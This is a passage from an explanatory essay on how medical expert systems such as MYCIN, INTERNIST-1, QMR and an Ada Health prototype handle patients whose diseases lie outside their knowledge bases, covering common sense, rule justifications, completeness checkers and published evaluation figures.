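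Suppose disease A has 60 points and disease B has 35, and the patient also has a striking finding worth 40 points that neither explains. Their scores drop to 20 and -5. Both are now poor, but A still leads by 25 points. The finding that most clearly suggests a disease outside the list has made no difference to which disease leads or by how much. (These scores are invented.)

INTERNIST-1 had some safeguards. After settling on one disease, it looked for another that could explain the remaining findings, so it did not simply ignore a striking one. When it could not separate the leading candidates, it asked more questions or suggested tests. These steps help most when the right disease is on the list.

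One MYCIN rule shows even more directly how a program can get from an unlisted organism to a list of familiar ones. Shortliffe cites it as a complicated rule that was easy to write in MYCIN's notation. The rule looks up the bacteria that usually enter the body where this infection did. It keeps those that match the patient's organism in stain, shape and need for oxygen, and concludes with a certainty factor of .8 that each is the organism's identity.

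This is sensible for a common infection. But if the patient has a new bacterium that stains and looks like the usual ones, the rule still fires because all its conditions are true, and every name it suggests is wrong.

Ranking by certainty factor may also put the listed candidates in the wrong order. In Adams's example, the evidence raised the probability of one condition from 80 to 90 percent and that of another from 20 to 80 percent. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is .5, while the second's is .75. A certainty factor mainly reflects how much the evidence has changed a condition's probability, and a condition that was already likely has less room to gain. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* accepts that there would be reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had to choose one best diagnosis. MYCIN usually didn't have to, because it recommended drugs that covered a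 group of likely organisms.

### Percentages that have to add up to 100

Probabilistic programs, though not strictly rule-based, are relevant here because their output can look more trustworthy than a certainty factor. Many of them calculate the probability of each disease on a fixed list, then normalise the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a program contains only diseases A and B and treats them as equally common, so each starts with a probability of one half. The "fit" of a disease is the probability that it would produce exactly the patient's findings. For one patient, the fit is 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B. The program multiplies each fit by one half, which gives 0.001 and 0.0005. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.0015, which gives 67 percent for A and 33 percent for B.

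Another patient's findings might have a fit of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and the program would again report 67 and 33 percent. If patients who have A or B typically show fits of around 0.2, the first patient probably has neither. The two patients still get identical percentages because the program compares A with B on the assumption that the patient has one of them.

The doctor might have taken the total of 0.0015 as a warning, but the division removes it from the result. Printing the total would not be enough, because a low total can be normal. If a disease causes each of twenty independent findings in 70 percent of patients, the chance that a patient has all twenty is only about 0.0008. A low total is therefore informative only when compared with the totals of patients whose disease is on the list. Builders can also add a "none of these" entry, so that the program can assign probability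 to the possibility that the patient has none of the listed diseases.

Certainty factors do not have this defect because they do not have to add up to 1. MYCIN could give every candidate a low value if the evidence for all of them was poor.

Normalisation also does little harm when nearly all patients have a disease on the list. F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds developed a simple probabilistic program for acute abdominal pain that used 55 indicators. Wyatt reports that it halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals. A closed list is therefore not enough reason to reject a program, though good average results do not show how it behaves with patients who have none of the listed diseases.

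### When MYCIN declined to answer

MYCIN could withhold an answer through at least three different mechanisms.

A condition such as "the organism is *E. coli*" counted as satisfied only if its certainty factor was above .2. Shortliffe says the team chose this threshold empirically, and that a lower certainty factor meant there was virtually no reasonable hypothesis.

The threshold was mainly meant to save time. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes it as a practical addition that stopped the program from pursuing rules with very little effect and asking the doctor needless questions. The University of Texas at Austin's *EMYCIN CF vs. Probability Theory* explains the same threshold in EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN's engine. If a rule has four conditions and the first three have factors of .01, .02 and .001, asking about the fourth is pointless. According to the same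 page, the threshold could prevent several pieces of weak support from adding up, but this does not seem to be a problem in practice.

The threshold did not stop weak rules from adding up if their conditions were certain. Three rules of 0.1 each raise the certainty of their shared conclusion to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, which passes the threshold. When a condition failed, the engine dropped the rule without telling the doctor that the evidence was too weak for an answer.

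MYCIN could also recommend no treatment. Each consultation started from a single goal rule. If an organism required therapy, and the program had considered possible organisms that had not grown in a culture, it listed possible drugs and chose the best. Otherwise it told the doctor that the patient did not require therapy. So unlike a program that can only choose between drugs, MYCIN had a correct answer available for a patient with no significant infection.

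"This patient needs no antibiotics" is a medical conclusion that a doctor may act on, and it is very different from "these rules cannot tell whether this patient needs antibiotics". MYCIN's design allowed for this difference in principle, since the "otherwise" part of a rule applied only if the conditions were known to be false. But a missing rule makes the two hard to separate, because the list of organisms that need treatment is empty both when no rule identifies the patient's infection and when the patient has no infection.

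Wyatt lists options that a doctor would consider besides choosing between antibiotics, including doing nothing, referring the patient and starting a trial of treatment. MYCIN's goal rule provided for doing nothing but had no branch for a referral.

If there was an infection to treat, a doctor who disliked the drugs MYCIN recommended could keep asking for the next best choice until the program had no reasonable alternative left.

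The most explicit refusal was the "unrecognized response" that McCarthy mentions. According to Shortliffe, the program first compared the typed answer with the list of expected ones, then looked for a synonym in its dictionary, and then checked whether a spelling mistake could explain the mismatch. It rejected the answer only if all these checks failed, and then it showed some examples of acceptable answers and asked again.

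The spelling check helped doctors who typed badly, and the program printed each correction it made. But the name of a new bacterium might differ from a listed one by only a letter or two. The program could then have substituted the listed name and continued the consultation, unless the doctor noticed the correction on the screen.

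## Why does the system not recognise the limits of its knowledge?

MYCIN rejected the name of a new bacterium by comparing the typed word with a list. It had no list of the kinds of patient its rules were good for, so it could not reject a patient in the same way.

People who built or criticised these systems have offered four explanations. The program may lack common sense, its rules may leave out the reasons behind them, the rule set may have gaps, or the program may keep no record of the cases its rules have already handled. These explanations are compatible, but each suggests a different repair. The case of the man with the raised hCG fits all four, so it is useful for comparing the repairs.

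### Missing common sense

McCarthy starts his criticism of MYCIN with its ontology, the set of things the program can have information about. This includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients are only partly represented, because MYCIN asks many questions about the current patient but never compares one patient's infection with another's.

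MYCIN cannot reject two weeks of tetracycline as a treatment for cholera because it has no way to represent a death, so it cannot work out that the patient will probably die before the two weeks are over. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN makes no prognosis. Its rules go straight from findings to treatment, so a doctor cannot ask it what will happen if the patient gets penicillin. The specialists had considered the effects of each treatment, but the rules contain only their conclusions.

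Adding "death" to the ontology would not have been enough. In cholera, the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestine is losing fluid, and McCarthy considered expressing what people know about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem. He also doubted that if-then rules could adequately hold everyday facts, such as that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why there was none, but a rule contains it only as part of one procedure.

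In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) examined MYCIN's rules at Stanford and found one stating that a male patient is not pregnant or breast-feeding. MYCIN therefore contained the fact that the program in the pregnant man story is supposed to have lacked. But the rule only leads from "male" to "not pregnant". If a patient entered as male showed strong evidence of pregnancy, the rule could not be used to question the entry, although a person would use the same fact to do so.

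McCarthy did not think this settled the case against MYCIN. He asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors for their own computers. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding users as idiots. In the discussion after the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any.

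The program's developers also left this job to people. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, lists criteria for problems that suit a MYCIN-like system. One is that the problem fits into a "closed world", which a limited vocabulary can fully describe. Somebody has to judge whether it does before building the system, and the doctor has to judge again for each patient.

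### What came of Cyc

Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to give programs common sense. The plan, as Compton and colleagues describe it, was to build specialised expert systems on top of Cyc that would fall back on its general knowledge in cases like the pregnant man.

Lenat (1995) suggests thinking of Cyc as an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions. It contains about a million statements, such as that people have to be awake to eat and that they cannot remember events that have not happened yet. It also states that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such things out because their writers assume every reader knows them, so Lenat's team had to enter them by hand.

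According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay based on archival research, Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by itself from reading and experiments, but Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) is just as negative about this whole line of research, and blames researchers for concentrating on knowledge while neglecting other things that common sense requires. It acknowledges, however, that Cyc also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules by 2019.

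Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, are more favourable to Cyc, as one would expect, since Lenat created it. Reasoning in a logical language that can express anything a person can say in English normally takes far too long. They say Cyc has ways to avoid this and can reason in real time.

It is hard to judge between these accounts from outside. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and can do. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, an obituary, Marcus writes that too few people in AI know of the project, and that many who do dismiss it as a failure. Cyc continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which adds that commercially successful knowledge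 graphs, such as Google's database of relationships between real-world things, mostly leave out everyday common sense.

Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues (2010), in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries*, extended Cyc's knowledge base by about 2 percent to answer questions from researchers at the Cleveland Clinic. The program might at first parse only fragments of a long question, but medical knowledge, common sense and grammar often left only one way to fit them together. Because the project used common sense to interpret questions rather than to check diagnoses, it does not show whether Cyc would have stopped an expert system from calling a man pregnant.

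Even a successful Cyc would not have prevented the errors that Compton and colleagues expect inside a system's own field. In one MYCIN rule that Clancey discusses, a petechial rash (tiny spots of bleeding under the skin) suggests that the bacterium *Neisseria* is causing a patient's meningitis, unless the patient has leukaemia, which can cause the same rash. If the person who wrote the rule had forgotten leukaemia, no amount of common-sense knowledge would have exposed the mistake.

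A system's general knowledge is also different from knowledge of its own gaps. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI, with broad knowledge of the world and a realistic model of what the system does and does not know as separate items. A program could contain millions of facts about the world but no information about which facts it lacks.

### Missing reasons

While working on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules, Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. They could show which rule the program had used, but not why the rule was right.

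His simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 8. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. In a young child, the drug settles in the growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
4. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

The rule contains only the child's age and the advice not to give tetracycline, which is enough for nearly all children. But suppose a child has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline can treat. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it, because the infection might kill the child and the drug will not. The program has no basis for an exception, because the rule does not include the reason, which is damage to the teeth, and would be the same if the drug were fatal.

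MYCIN's rule about steroids shows how leaving out the reason for a rule can also make it too narrow. The rule applies to patients with bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1). It omits the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

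A patient might be taking a new drug that weakens the immune response as much as steroids do but is not in the knowledge base. A doctor who understands the steroids rule will suspect the same bacteria. But the rule will not fire, so the right organism may be missing from the program's list unless another rule covers the patient.

For the man with the raised hCG, the missing reason is that the placenta produces the hormone in pregnancy. A program that stored this, along with the fact that men have no placenta, could reject the pregnancy and then look for another source of the hormone, which might lead it to the tumour. With common sense alone, it could only have ruled out pregnancy.

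MYCIN also did not record what kind of justification each rule had. *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods by definition, so a rule based on that fact is safe for any patient. *Major Lessons from This Work* contrasts such definitions with statistical correlations, such as the one between outbreaks of meningococcal meningitis and crowded living conditions. A rule based on a correlation may stop working in another town or decade. MYCIN generally treated both kinds alike, so it could not give correlations less weight when the patient was unusual. The certainty factor does not solve this because, as Clancey found, in causal rules it usually mixed judgements of probability with judgements of costs and benefits.

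Clancey also describes a real event that he judged MYCIN's rules would have failed to handle. A few years earlier, meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* had appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had caught it without going there. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. The disease itself behaved as usual, so a specialist could fit the new route of infection into what he already knew. Clancey does not report entering one of these patients into MYCIN, so his conclusion rests on his knowledge of the rules, which he knew very well.

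The obvious remedy is to put the reasons for the rules into the knowledge base. Clancey and his colleagues made some progress towards this with NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN with explicit hierarchies of findings and diseases, and general strategies such as considering unusual causes of a disease after common ones. Before asking about a low white-cell count, for example, it would ask whether anything had weakened the patient's defences. That wider question might well have helped the patient on the new drug. But Clancey says that none of the systems he compared, including NEOMYCIN, represented the knowledge that justifies the rules or used it in reasoning.

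He also gives grounds for doubting that reasons would solve everything. A doctor often cannot observe the steps of a disease, and may work out how bacteria entered the body only after making the diagnosis. Doctors who follow a rule often cannot say why it is correct. The explanations also have no natural end. For example, a few more questions about the tetracycline rule lead to chemical bonding.

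The explanation for a rule can also be wrong even when the rule is right. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember a useful sign. A program that relied on it to decide when the rule applies could easily get the rule's limits wrong.

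*Major Lessons from This Work* partly defends rules against the charge that they are "shallow", meaning that they contain no causal knowledge. The charge was largely true of MYCIN, but builders can write the causal steps as additional rules. The chapter admits that the program could then use this knowledge only in the chains of inference where it fits. An engineer, by contrast, can use one circuit diagram for many purposes.

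### Gaps in the rules

A less ambitious approach is to search the rules for gaps before anyone uses them. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that did this for ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. According to Preece, the program is generally believed to be the first such tool. The usual alternative was to run test cases, but even hundreds of them can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base has no errors left.

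The checker works as follows:

1. It groups together the rules that answer the same question in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs.
2. It lists all the conditions that the rules in the group use.
3. It makes a table with a row for every possible combination of their values.
4. It fills in what the rules conclude for each row. It then reports the rows where rules contradict or duplicate each other, and those where no rule applies.

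The paper's example is a group of seven rules about the dose of the drug cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. Someone has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether this has caused errors. The rules use three conditions with two values each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In the table below, "low" means that the patient's blood counts call for a reduced dose.

| Blood counts | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after radiation? | What the checker finds |
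|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | First | Yes | One rule, plus the default rule as a reserve |
| Low | First | Yes | Two rules that duplicate each other |
| Adequate | First | No | Only the default rule |
| Low | First | No | No rule |
| Adequate | Later | Yes | One rule, plus the default rule as a reserve |
| Low | Later | Yes | Two rules that contradict each other |
| Adequate | Later | No | Only the default rule |
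| Low | Later | No | No rule |

In the contradictory row, one rule gives 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, whichever is lower. The other rule starts from the same figure but reduces it further because of the blood counts.

Both gaps concern patients who have low blood counts and have not recently had radiation. Chemotherapy often lowers blood counts, so such patients are unlikely to be rare. For each gap, the checker drafts a rule with the conditions filled in and leaves the dose for the specialist to fill in.

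Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while the knowledge base was still growing. It suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found contradictions and duplicates, usually because a rule had the wrong context and so ended up in the wrong table. The specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues do not report how many errors of each kind there were, or whether ONCOCIN gave better advice afterwards.

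Some combinations make no sense. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the version of the paper in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples. A checker that expects a rule for every combination will also prompt for rules about these, so an expert has to mark the gaps that do not matter. Suwa and colleagues planned to store this information so that the program would not prompt for the same rules again.

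A more serious limitation comes from the second step, which gives the table columns only for conditions that some rule in the group already uses. The method can therefore find combinations that the builders overlooked, but not conditions they never thought of. In the toy knowledge base, the only rule about pregnancy has a single condition, a raised hCG. The checker would make a table with two rows and report that no rule covers a normal hCG. It would find nothing wrong with the row for a raised hCG, because the table has no column for the patient's sex. The patient with raised calcium would not appear in any table.

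TEIRESIAS, an earlier Stanford program, helped somewhat with this by comparing each new rule with existing rules on the same subject and suggesting conditions that those rules usually had and the new one lacked. If several other rules about pregnancy had included a condition on the patient's sex, it would have suggested adding that condition to this rule.

Given the declaration that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible, EVA, the Lockheed tool, tries to prove that both can be true of the same case. It works backwards through the rules, and when it reaches a fact that a user would enter, it assumes the user has entered it. In the toy knowledge base, "male" is already an entry, and "pregnant" follows from the entry "raised hCG". EVA would therefore report that a male patient with a raised hCG leads to a contradiction, and the builders could correct the rule before such a patient arrived.

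Anyone who thinks to declare that a patient cannot be both male and pregnant could instead add "and the patient is female" to the pregnancy rule. The declaration has the advantage of covering every rule that concludes pregnancy, including rules added later. But 100 findings and conclusions make 4,950 pairs to consider, and few are as obviously incompatible as this one.

EVA did less about missing rules. Preece says it could detect only some of their symptoms. Lockheed had hoped EVA would check any knowledge-based system written in any language, but achieved this only in a limited way. By the time of Preece's survey, the company had stopped developing EVA, and nobody inside or outside Lockheed was using it. One of the main reasons was that the version of the programming language it depended on was hard to move to other computers.

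### How many combinations are there?

Eight rows fit on a page, but a patient's whole record has far more combinations. The thyroid cases that Compton and colleagues worked with had 32 attributes each. Suppose every attribute could take only three values, such as low, normal and high. The number of possible combinations would then be

> 3³² ≈ 1.85 × 10¹⁵

The data set contained 21,822 cases. Even if all were different, they would cover only about one combination in 85 billion. An expert working without a break at one combination per second would need about 59 million years to judge every combination.

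A single rule can cover many combinations, so in one respect the task is easier than it looks. A rule with two conditions ignores the other 30 attributes and so applies to one ninth of all combinations. Nine such rules could provide an answer for every possible patient, and so could one default rule. In the ONCOCIN example, the default rule alone covers two of the eight rows, and the checker accepts this.

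It is therefore much easier to build a knowledge base that always has an answer than to know that a rule is right for all of the roughly 200 trillion combinations it covers. Even the default rule that prints "no abnormality detected" would satisfy a check for missing rules.

Asking experts about the gaps may not help much, because their answers become more speculative outside their experience. If a checker shows a specialist a drafted rule with a blank in it, the specialist may fill the blank with a guess, which then looks like any other rule in the knowledge base. A gap that would have led to a silent failure can then lead to a plausible wrong answer instead.

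ONCOCIN probably had this problem less than most systems because its rules came from written treatment protocols, which builders of general diagnostic systems do not have. The protocols specified when and how to change a dose, so the specialist could often look up the missing value.

### No record of earlier cases

According to Compton and colleagues, a conventional expert system stores its rules but not the range of patients for whom they have fired, so it has nothing to compare a new patient with. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may notice that the next one is different, even before he knows whether the difference matters. McCarthy had noticed that MYCIN never compared two patients, and he thought this would make it difficult to modify the program to learn from experience.

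Suppose the pregnancy rule has fired for 500 patients, all women, and now fires for a man. The rule's only condition concerns hCG, and the engine finds that he meets it, as the women did. The program has not kept the women's records. If it had, it could have detected that he is the first patient recorded as male, without being told that men do not become pregnant.

Compton and colleagues point out that a high test score before a system goes into use means only that the system will probably make few errors. Nobody can tell from the score which errors it will make, when they will occur or how much they will matter. A comment from a rule that has fired twice also looks as authoritative on a laboratory report as one from a rule that has fired correctly for 5,000 patients.

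The remedy is to store the values that occur in the cases each rule handles, and to issue a prudence warning when a new patient has a value not already stored for that rule. Nobody has to write rules for trillions of combinations that may never occur, because the program only has to flag the unusual patients who arrive. The warning does not supply the answer, so a person still has to work out, for example, why a man has a raised hCG.

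The program can still be right about an unusual case, however. The first 95-year-old with low haemoglobin and low ferritin is a new case for the anaemia rule, but the diagnosis of iron deficiency is probably still correct. With 32 attributes per patient, something about a case will often be new.

The program can also get a familiar case wrong. If a rule has misdiagnosed the same kind of patient for years and nobody has corrected it, those patients count as normal in the record. The record is evidence of competence only if somebody has checked the conclusions. It must also include the detail that makes a patient unusual. Such a program might have classed the Bay Area patients with *Coccidioides* meningitis as ordinary unless someone had entered their travel history.

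## How often has the failure been measured?

Very few studies count the answers that a medical program gives to patients whose disease it does not cover. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers usually measure how often a program finds the right diagnosis and treat every miss alike, whether the disease is missing from the knowledge base or the program ranks it too low.

Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on programs that list possible diagnoses. They looked for twelve kinds of result, including the length of the lists, the time a doctor needs to use the program, and its cost. They did not look for how many diseases are missing from a program or what the program does when a patient has one of them.

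How often the failure happens in practice depends on how many patients fall outside the knowledge base and how often the program answers them anyway. If 20 percent of patients are out of scope and the program gives 90 percent of those an answer, 18 percent of all patients get an answer that cannot be fully right. Researchers have estimated the share of uncovered patients several times, but how the program responds to them mostly has to be inferred from its design.

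### Four diagnostic programs and 105 difficult cases

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (the successor to INTERNIST-1), all sold to doctors. Iliad and Meditel were probabilistic, while DXplain and QMR scored diseases using weighted links between diseases and findings, so none of the four was rule-based in the way MYCIN was. The results are still relevant to rule-based systems because all four programs could suggest only diseases that their builders had entered.

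Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all based on real patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary supplied by each program's developer, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts drew up their own lists for comparison.

The lowest-scoring program listed the correct diagnosis in 52 percent of cases, and the highest-scoring program did so in 71 percent. The experts considered an average of 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggestions relevant, depending on the program. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed.

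However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but found relevant. A mostly irrelevant list can therefore still help a doctor who knows which suggestions to ignore, and Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for such doctors.

The most important figure here is second-hand. Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, report that the correct diagnosis was missing from the programs' knowledge bases in 9 to 27 percent of these cases, or roughly 9 to 28 of the 105 patients, depending on the program.

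Berner and colleagues report that each program produced a list for each patient, so the programs apparently gave suggestions even for patients whose diagnoses they did not cover. The lists for those patients could not contain the correct diagnosis.

This is probably the closest thing to a direct count of the failure. But the experts chose difficult cases, so the share of patients whose disease is missing from the program may be lower in an ordinary clinic. A list of possible diagnoses is also a weaker claim than a single diagnosis. If the list includes a disease closely related to the missing one, it may still lead the doctor to order the right test.

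### How much do missing diseases explain?

The scores rise if only covered cases count, since all the successes are among them:

> success rate in covered cases = success rate in all cases / share of cases covered

The ranges above limit how often each program could have succeeded in the cases it covered, although they do not show which program had which gaps. The lowest-scoring program succeeded in 52 percent of all cases and covered between 73 and 91 percent of them, so its success rate in covered cases was between 57 and 71 percent. Even at the upper figure, it missed more than a quarter of the diseases it contained. The highest-scoring program's success rate in covered cases, calculated the same way, was between 78 and 97 percent.

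Riches and colleagues list this test with 63 cases instead of 105, and with relevance scores of 21 to 46 percent. They do not explain the difference. The 63 may be the cases whose diagnoses all four programs covered. If each program lacked the diagnosis in 9 to 27 percent of cases, often in different cases, at least one program could easily have lacked it in each of the other 42. This is a guess, but it would also fit the higher relevance scores.

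Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) analysed the 105 cases further in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. All four programs were significantly more likely to succeed when their knowledge base contained the diagnosis. The researchers also concluded that finding the correct diagnosis was not related to how many diagnoses a program suggested.

Doctors at a teaching hospital in Calgary distinguished between the two kinds of miss when they tested QMR in 1995 and 1996. They used the records of 154 patients who had come to the hospital with an undiagnosed illness and later received a definite diagnosis. Two doctors who knew QMR but were not experts in it independently entered the information available at referral. A case counted as a success if the correct diagnosis was among the program's first five.

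QMR contained the correct diagnosis for 137 of the 154 patients. One doctor succeeded in 62 cases (40 percent) and the other in 56 (36 percent). Among the 137 patients whose diagnosis QMR contained, their success rates were 45 and 41 percent.

The 17 patients whose disease was not in QMR therefore account for less than a fifth of the failures. In the other failures, QMR contained the disease but did not rank it high enough. One woman had an abscess involving an ovary and fallopian tube, and the program ranked this diagnosis 156th on a list of more than 200, too low to be much use to a busy doctor.

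The 154 patients had 73 different diagnoses, and QMR contained 57 of them, or 78 percent. It covered a larger share of the patients, 89 percent, because it contained the common diseases, such as blood clots in the lungs, which 12 patients had. Since common diseases count for more in an average across patients, a good average is weak evidence of how well a program handles patients with rare diseases.

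### Tests that leave out the failure

The INTERNIST-1 evaluation selected only patients whose diseases the program covered. The 19 cases that Miller and colleagues kept contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of these right, 17 as firm conclusions and 8 as the leading candidate on a list it left unresolved. The hospital's doctors got 28 right, and the specialists who discussed the cases in the journal got 35.

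The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, 5 of them as firm conclusions. In 4 of those 5 cases, the specialists had also made a wrong diagnosis. Every major diagnosis was in the knowledge base, so a missing disease cannot explain these errors.

The program found 58 percent of the diagnoses in the 19 cases, but by a rough calculation it would have found about 44 percent overall if the 23 excluded cases had been included. The calculation assumes that the excluded cases had as many major diagnoses each as the 19 did, or about 52 in total. At least 23 of these were missing from the knowledge base, and the calculation assumes that the program would have found 58 percent of the other 29. The true figure could be lower, because some of the excluded cases may have had more than one missing diagnosis.

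Miller and colleagues were open about the exclusions and said that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Later research has the same problem. A review by Riches and colleagues found a particularly high risk of bias in how studies selected cases, typically because the selection was not random or some cases were inappropriately excluded. Across the studies they combined, programs listed the correct diagnosis in an average of 70 percent of cases, but individual results ranged from 25 to 98 percent, so the average does not predict much about any one program.

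Longer lists can also raise the score, because Riches and colleagues count a success if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. In the studies that reported list length, lists from Meditel and QMR averaged between 40 and 50 diagnoses. Only 3 of the 36 articles involved doctors using a program in real time.

Most of the evidence on coverage also comes from general diagnostic programs. Cahan and Cimino point out that these programs never spread the way narrow rule-based systems did.

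### Twenty breathless patients in Basel

Knowledge bases have grown from about 500 disease profiles in INTERNIST-1 to more than 2,400 diseases in DXplain by the time Cahan and Cimino wrote. They also report that leading specialists consider a complete knowledge base infeasible because medical knowledge grows faster than people can enter it.

The gaps were still considerable in a recent hospital test. Timiliotis, Blümke and colleagues tested a prototype from Ada Health at the University Hospital Basel (*A Novel Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals*, 2022). The program is probabilistic, and its knowledge base contained more than 1,300 conditions and 11,000 symptoms and other findings. Some of the researchers worked for the company.

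The patients were 20 adults who came to the emergency department with breathlessness and were likely to be admitted. A study doctor followed each of them through the hospital and entered their details into the program, which took one and a half to two hours per patient. The treating doctors did not see the results.

For 4 of the 20 patients, the final diagnosis was not in the knowledge base. This figure is very uncertain because the sample is so small, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent. The team also compared the program with up to five diagnoses per patient from the hospital's records. The knowledge base covered about 70 percent of the 93 diagnoses recorded at discharge, with half credit for inexact matches.

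The program lacked findings as well as diseases. All 20 patients had both relevant test results and relevant details in their medical history that the doctor could not enter. For example, he could not record a patient's medication, so the program could not properly account for side effects. A patient can therefore be out of scope even if his disease is in the knowledge base, because the program never receives the fact that points to it.

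In two cases, the relevant finding was available in the program but hard to locate. The doctor had to know the program's exact name for it before the program could make accurate suggestions. The researchers also asked a former Ada employee to enter the cases again. The correct diagnosis was then among the first five in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 when the study doctor entered the information available at discharge.

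The published figures do not establish that the former employee got the program to find all 16 covered diagnoses and that it failed only in the 4 uncovered cases. Three doctors judged whether the program's suggestions matched the hospital's diagnosis, and they had no fixed criteria. They may have accepted a related condition when the exact one was missing.

Timiliotis and colleagues do not report what the program suggested for the four patients whose diseases it did not cover. It very probably suggested something, because it listed the five most probable conditions as soon as a doctor entered a finding and opened the main page. The team recorded this list for each visit, and those records would show whether the program suggested diseases closely related to the missing ones or unrelated ones.

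The program also ranked conditions by "fit", meaning how well they explained the findings regardless of how common they were. This could help a doctor notice a rare disease, but only if the disease was in the knowledge base.

The four tests give quite different figures for missing diagnoses:

| Program | Cases | Share with a missing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 42 published cases, often with several major diagnoses | 55% |
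| DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR | 105 difficult cases | 9 to 27%, depending on the program |
| QMR | 154 hospital patients with an undiagnosed illness | 11% |
| Ada prototype | 20 hospital patients with breathlessness | 20% |

The figures do not show a trend over time. INTERNIST-1's figure is high partly because a case counted as uncovered if any of its major diagnoses was missing, while the other tests looked for a single correct diagnosis. Difficult cases also tend to include more rare diseases than ordinary hospital admissions. To learn how often a program will be out of scope, a hospital has to test it on its own patients.

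### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are programs that give patients a list of possible causes for their complaints or advice on how urgently they need care. Many use probabilities or other methods instead of if-then rules, but the same question about coverage applies to them.

Cahan and Cimino summarise an evaluation that tested 23 symptom checkers on standardised cases. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34 percent of cases and among the first 20 in 58 percent. Their advice about urgency was inappropriate in 20 percent of emergencies and 45 percent of other cases.

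These general error rates do not show how many of the missed diseases were absent from the programs, or how often a program told the user that it had no good explanation. The risk is arguably greater than in the hospital tests, because a patient at home is less able than a doctor to recognise that a list is wrong.

Professional programs do not necessarily name the right disease first more often than symptom checkers do. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* describes a test of 117 cases from medical literature and study material for students. DXplain and a new prototype with over 2,000 diseases each put the correct diagnosis first in 33 percent of the cases. The symptom-checker evaluation used different cases, so the similar percentages do not mean that the programs are equally good.

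Measuring the failure directly would not be hard. Researchers could take a program that diagnoses a disease well, delete that disease from its knowledge base, and enter the same patients with that disease again. Knowing that every patient was out of scope, they could record how often the program named another disease, how high it scored the wrong diagnosis, and how often it gave no answer. Repeating this for each disease would show which gaps lead to the most convincing wrong answers.

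### A program that was wrong in one part and silent in another

A small test of a rule-based system comes closer to such a count. *A data-driven approach to clinical decision support in tinnitus retraining therapy* (Tarnowska, Ras and Jastreboff, 2022) describes a prototype for treating tinnitus, or ringing in the ears. The therapy combines counselling with devices that produce a low background sound, and it needs experienced staff, who are scarce.

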